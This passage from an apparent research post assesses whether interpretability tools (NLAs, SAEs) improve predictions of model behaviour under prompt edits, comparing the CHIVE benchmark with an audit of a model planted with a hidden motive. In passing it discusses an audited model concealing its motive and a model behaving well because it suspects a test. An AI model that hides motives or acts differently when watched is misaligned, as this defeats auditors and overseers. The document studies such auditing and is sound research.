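| With NLA | 0.808 | 0.812 | 0.654 |
| With SAE | 0.812 | 0.809 | 0.746 |

No tool improved any predictor, and two made Gemini's predictions considerably worse. With Opus, the researchers varied the number of calls and the number of tokens read per call, and had another model spend a night trying to improve the prompts and settings, but none of this helped. The result was the same for Qwen3-8B, even when it wrote out its reasoning first. The test used more than a thousand claims, so an improvement of a few hundredths would probably have shown up.

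The tools influenced Opus's verdicts. The NLA changed Opus's verdict on 16% of true claims and 10% of false ones, mostly towards "no effect". Opus's accuracy rose from 74% to 81% on false claims but fell from 73% to 63% on true ones.

The NLA's descriptions helped Opus predict Gemma's behaviour in some cases and misled it in others. In one case, Gemma wrongly explained some decompiled code as a trick to prevent compiler optimisation, and the descriptions repeated that idea without mentioning decompilers. Opus correctly inferred that Gemma would make the same mistake without the surrounding context. In another case, Gemma looked up a streaming channel called "xqc", a name it had copied from the default setting of a different tool. The descriptions were about famous streamers, so Opus inferred that Gemma had chosen the channel because the streamer was famous. This was wrong, although Opus had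 answered correctly with the transcript alone.

The descriptions usually covered both the part of the prompt that mattered and the behaviour, but a judge found an explicit statement that the first caused the second for only 3 of 479 true claims. Looser hints appeared for 47% of true claims and 30% of false ones, so they carried some information. Adding these hints to the transcript-only prediction raised its AUC by only 0.001, which suggests that Opus could already get nearly all of that information from the transcript.

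### Task, tools or comparison

The two studies seem to disagree only about NLAs. SAEs failed to help in both, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' audit did not include Activation Oracles. The disagreement could come from a difference in the NLAs' quality, since the audit used one built for its target and CHIVE used publicly released ones for smaller open models. No experiment has ruled this out by using the same NLA on both tasks.

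The tasks also differ in whether the relevant information stands out, which seems more important. An auditor will notice a reference to reward-model bias in the middle of a recipe, even among many false statements, because it is out of place. The behaviours in CHIVE are caused by ordinary material already in the prompt, such as the word "max", so a description that mentions "max" adds nothing. The predictor needs to know whether the word caused the behaviour, and the descriptions leave that out. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues also favour this explanation.

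The comparisons also left different amounts of room for improvement. The audited model hid its motive, and agents without NLAs almost never found it. The transcript-only predictor in CHIVE started with an AUC of 0.81 and was given a specific hypothesis to judge, whereas the auditor had to think of one. The high baseline doesn't fully explain the CHIVE result, though. In the version where Qwen3-8B reasoned first, the researchers kept only the claims on which the transcript-only predictor was unsure. Its AUC fell from 0.87 to 0.78, and the tools still didn't help.

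On balance, the task looks like the main reason. This could be tested by writing claims like CHIVE's about the planted model, such as that it would still add chocolate if the prompt said no reward model would see the recipe. If the audit's own NLA didn't improve predictions there, it would be good at revealing a strange idea but not at showing how that idea affects behaviour.

The null result may not extend to cases where nobody can run the experiment, since CHIVE excludes them by design. *Evaluating Explanations of LLM Behavior In The Wild with Counterfactual Experiments*, the post that accompanied the paper, points out that interpretability is most useful in these cases. For example, a model may refrain from harm because it suspects a test, and it may be very hard to build a convincing version of the same situation that doesn't raise that suspicion. Still, a description that "the model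 saw its action as legitimate" is reassuring only if the model would have acted differently had it not seen the action that way, and the tools failed to improve predictions of this kind. The post treats causal claims based on these tools as suggestive evidence for now, which seems right.

### What the agent could have worked out anyway

A behavioural test can check whether an explanation gives its reader new information about the target. CHIVE gets the correct answer by running the target again, so the answer doesn't depend on the knowledge of the explainer, the predictor or the tester. The transcript-only condition, like the text-only baseline for verbalizers, measures what the predictor can work out by itself.

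Without that condition, the predictor's own reasoning would hide the weakness of the explanations. An AUC of 0.808 with an NLA would look like a success if nobody had measured 0.814 without the NLA. A capable agent can ignore a bad explanation or fill in what a vague one leaves out. Given the explanation "medical text" and a transcript about two drugs, it may work out the interaction and predict every edit correctly. The post notes that most case studies in system cards, the reports that companies publish about new models, don't include a comparison with someone who only read the transcript.

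The same problem affects the claim that tools are useful for suggesting hypotheses. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues took four case studies from the NLA paper, including one in which an early version of Opus 4.6 answered an English prompt in Russian. They described each behaviour without its cause and asked Claude Opus 4.1 and 4.5, both trained before the NLA paper appeared, for their five best guesses at the cause. For every case study, both models listed the published cause among their first three guesses in at least six of ten attempts. In the Russian case, Opus 4.1 listed the cause, faulty training data, first in nine of ten attempts.

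An agent that reads an NLA's output and then proposes the correct cause might have proposed it without the output. The people who wrote the descriptions knew the answers, which may have made the guesses easier. The NLA could still have been useful, since an investigator has to find out which guess is right.

The choice of predictor can also make an explanation look better or worse than it is. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues trained models to explain their own behaviour and gave the explanations to five other models as predictors, from Gemma-3-12B to Opus 4.8. The explanations helped the weakest predictors and misled the strongest, because they were specific, confident and often wrong. A weak predictor may benefit from any sensible remark about the transcript, so its improvement isn't evidence that the explanation contains information from inside the target.

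They checked for such inside information more directly by training models to predict the effects of prompt edits. They trained Qwen3-8B on about 24,000 claims about its own behaviour, and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on the same claims. Llama predicted Qwen's behaviour as well as Qwen did, and the result was the same with the roles reversed. The models therefore seem to have learned about the target from the examples, not from special access to their own states. More training might change that, since both models may still have been learning the target's general habits.

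When the predictor is an agent with tools, the tester can record its prediction before and after it reads an explanation. The change is easier to attribute to the explanation than the final score is. Some of the explanations should come from a different transcript, without the agent knowing which. If these change the agent's predictions as often and improve them as much as the real ones do, the agent is working out its predictions without relying on the explanations.
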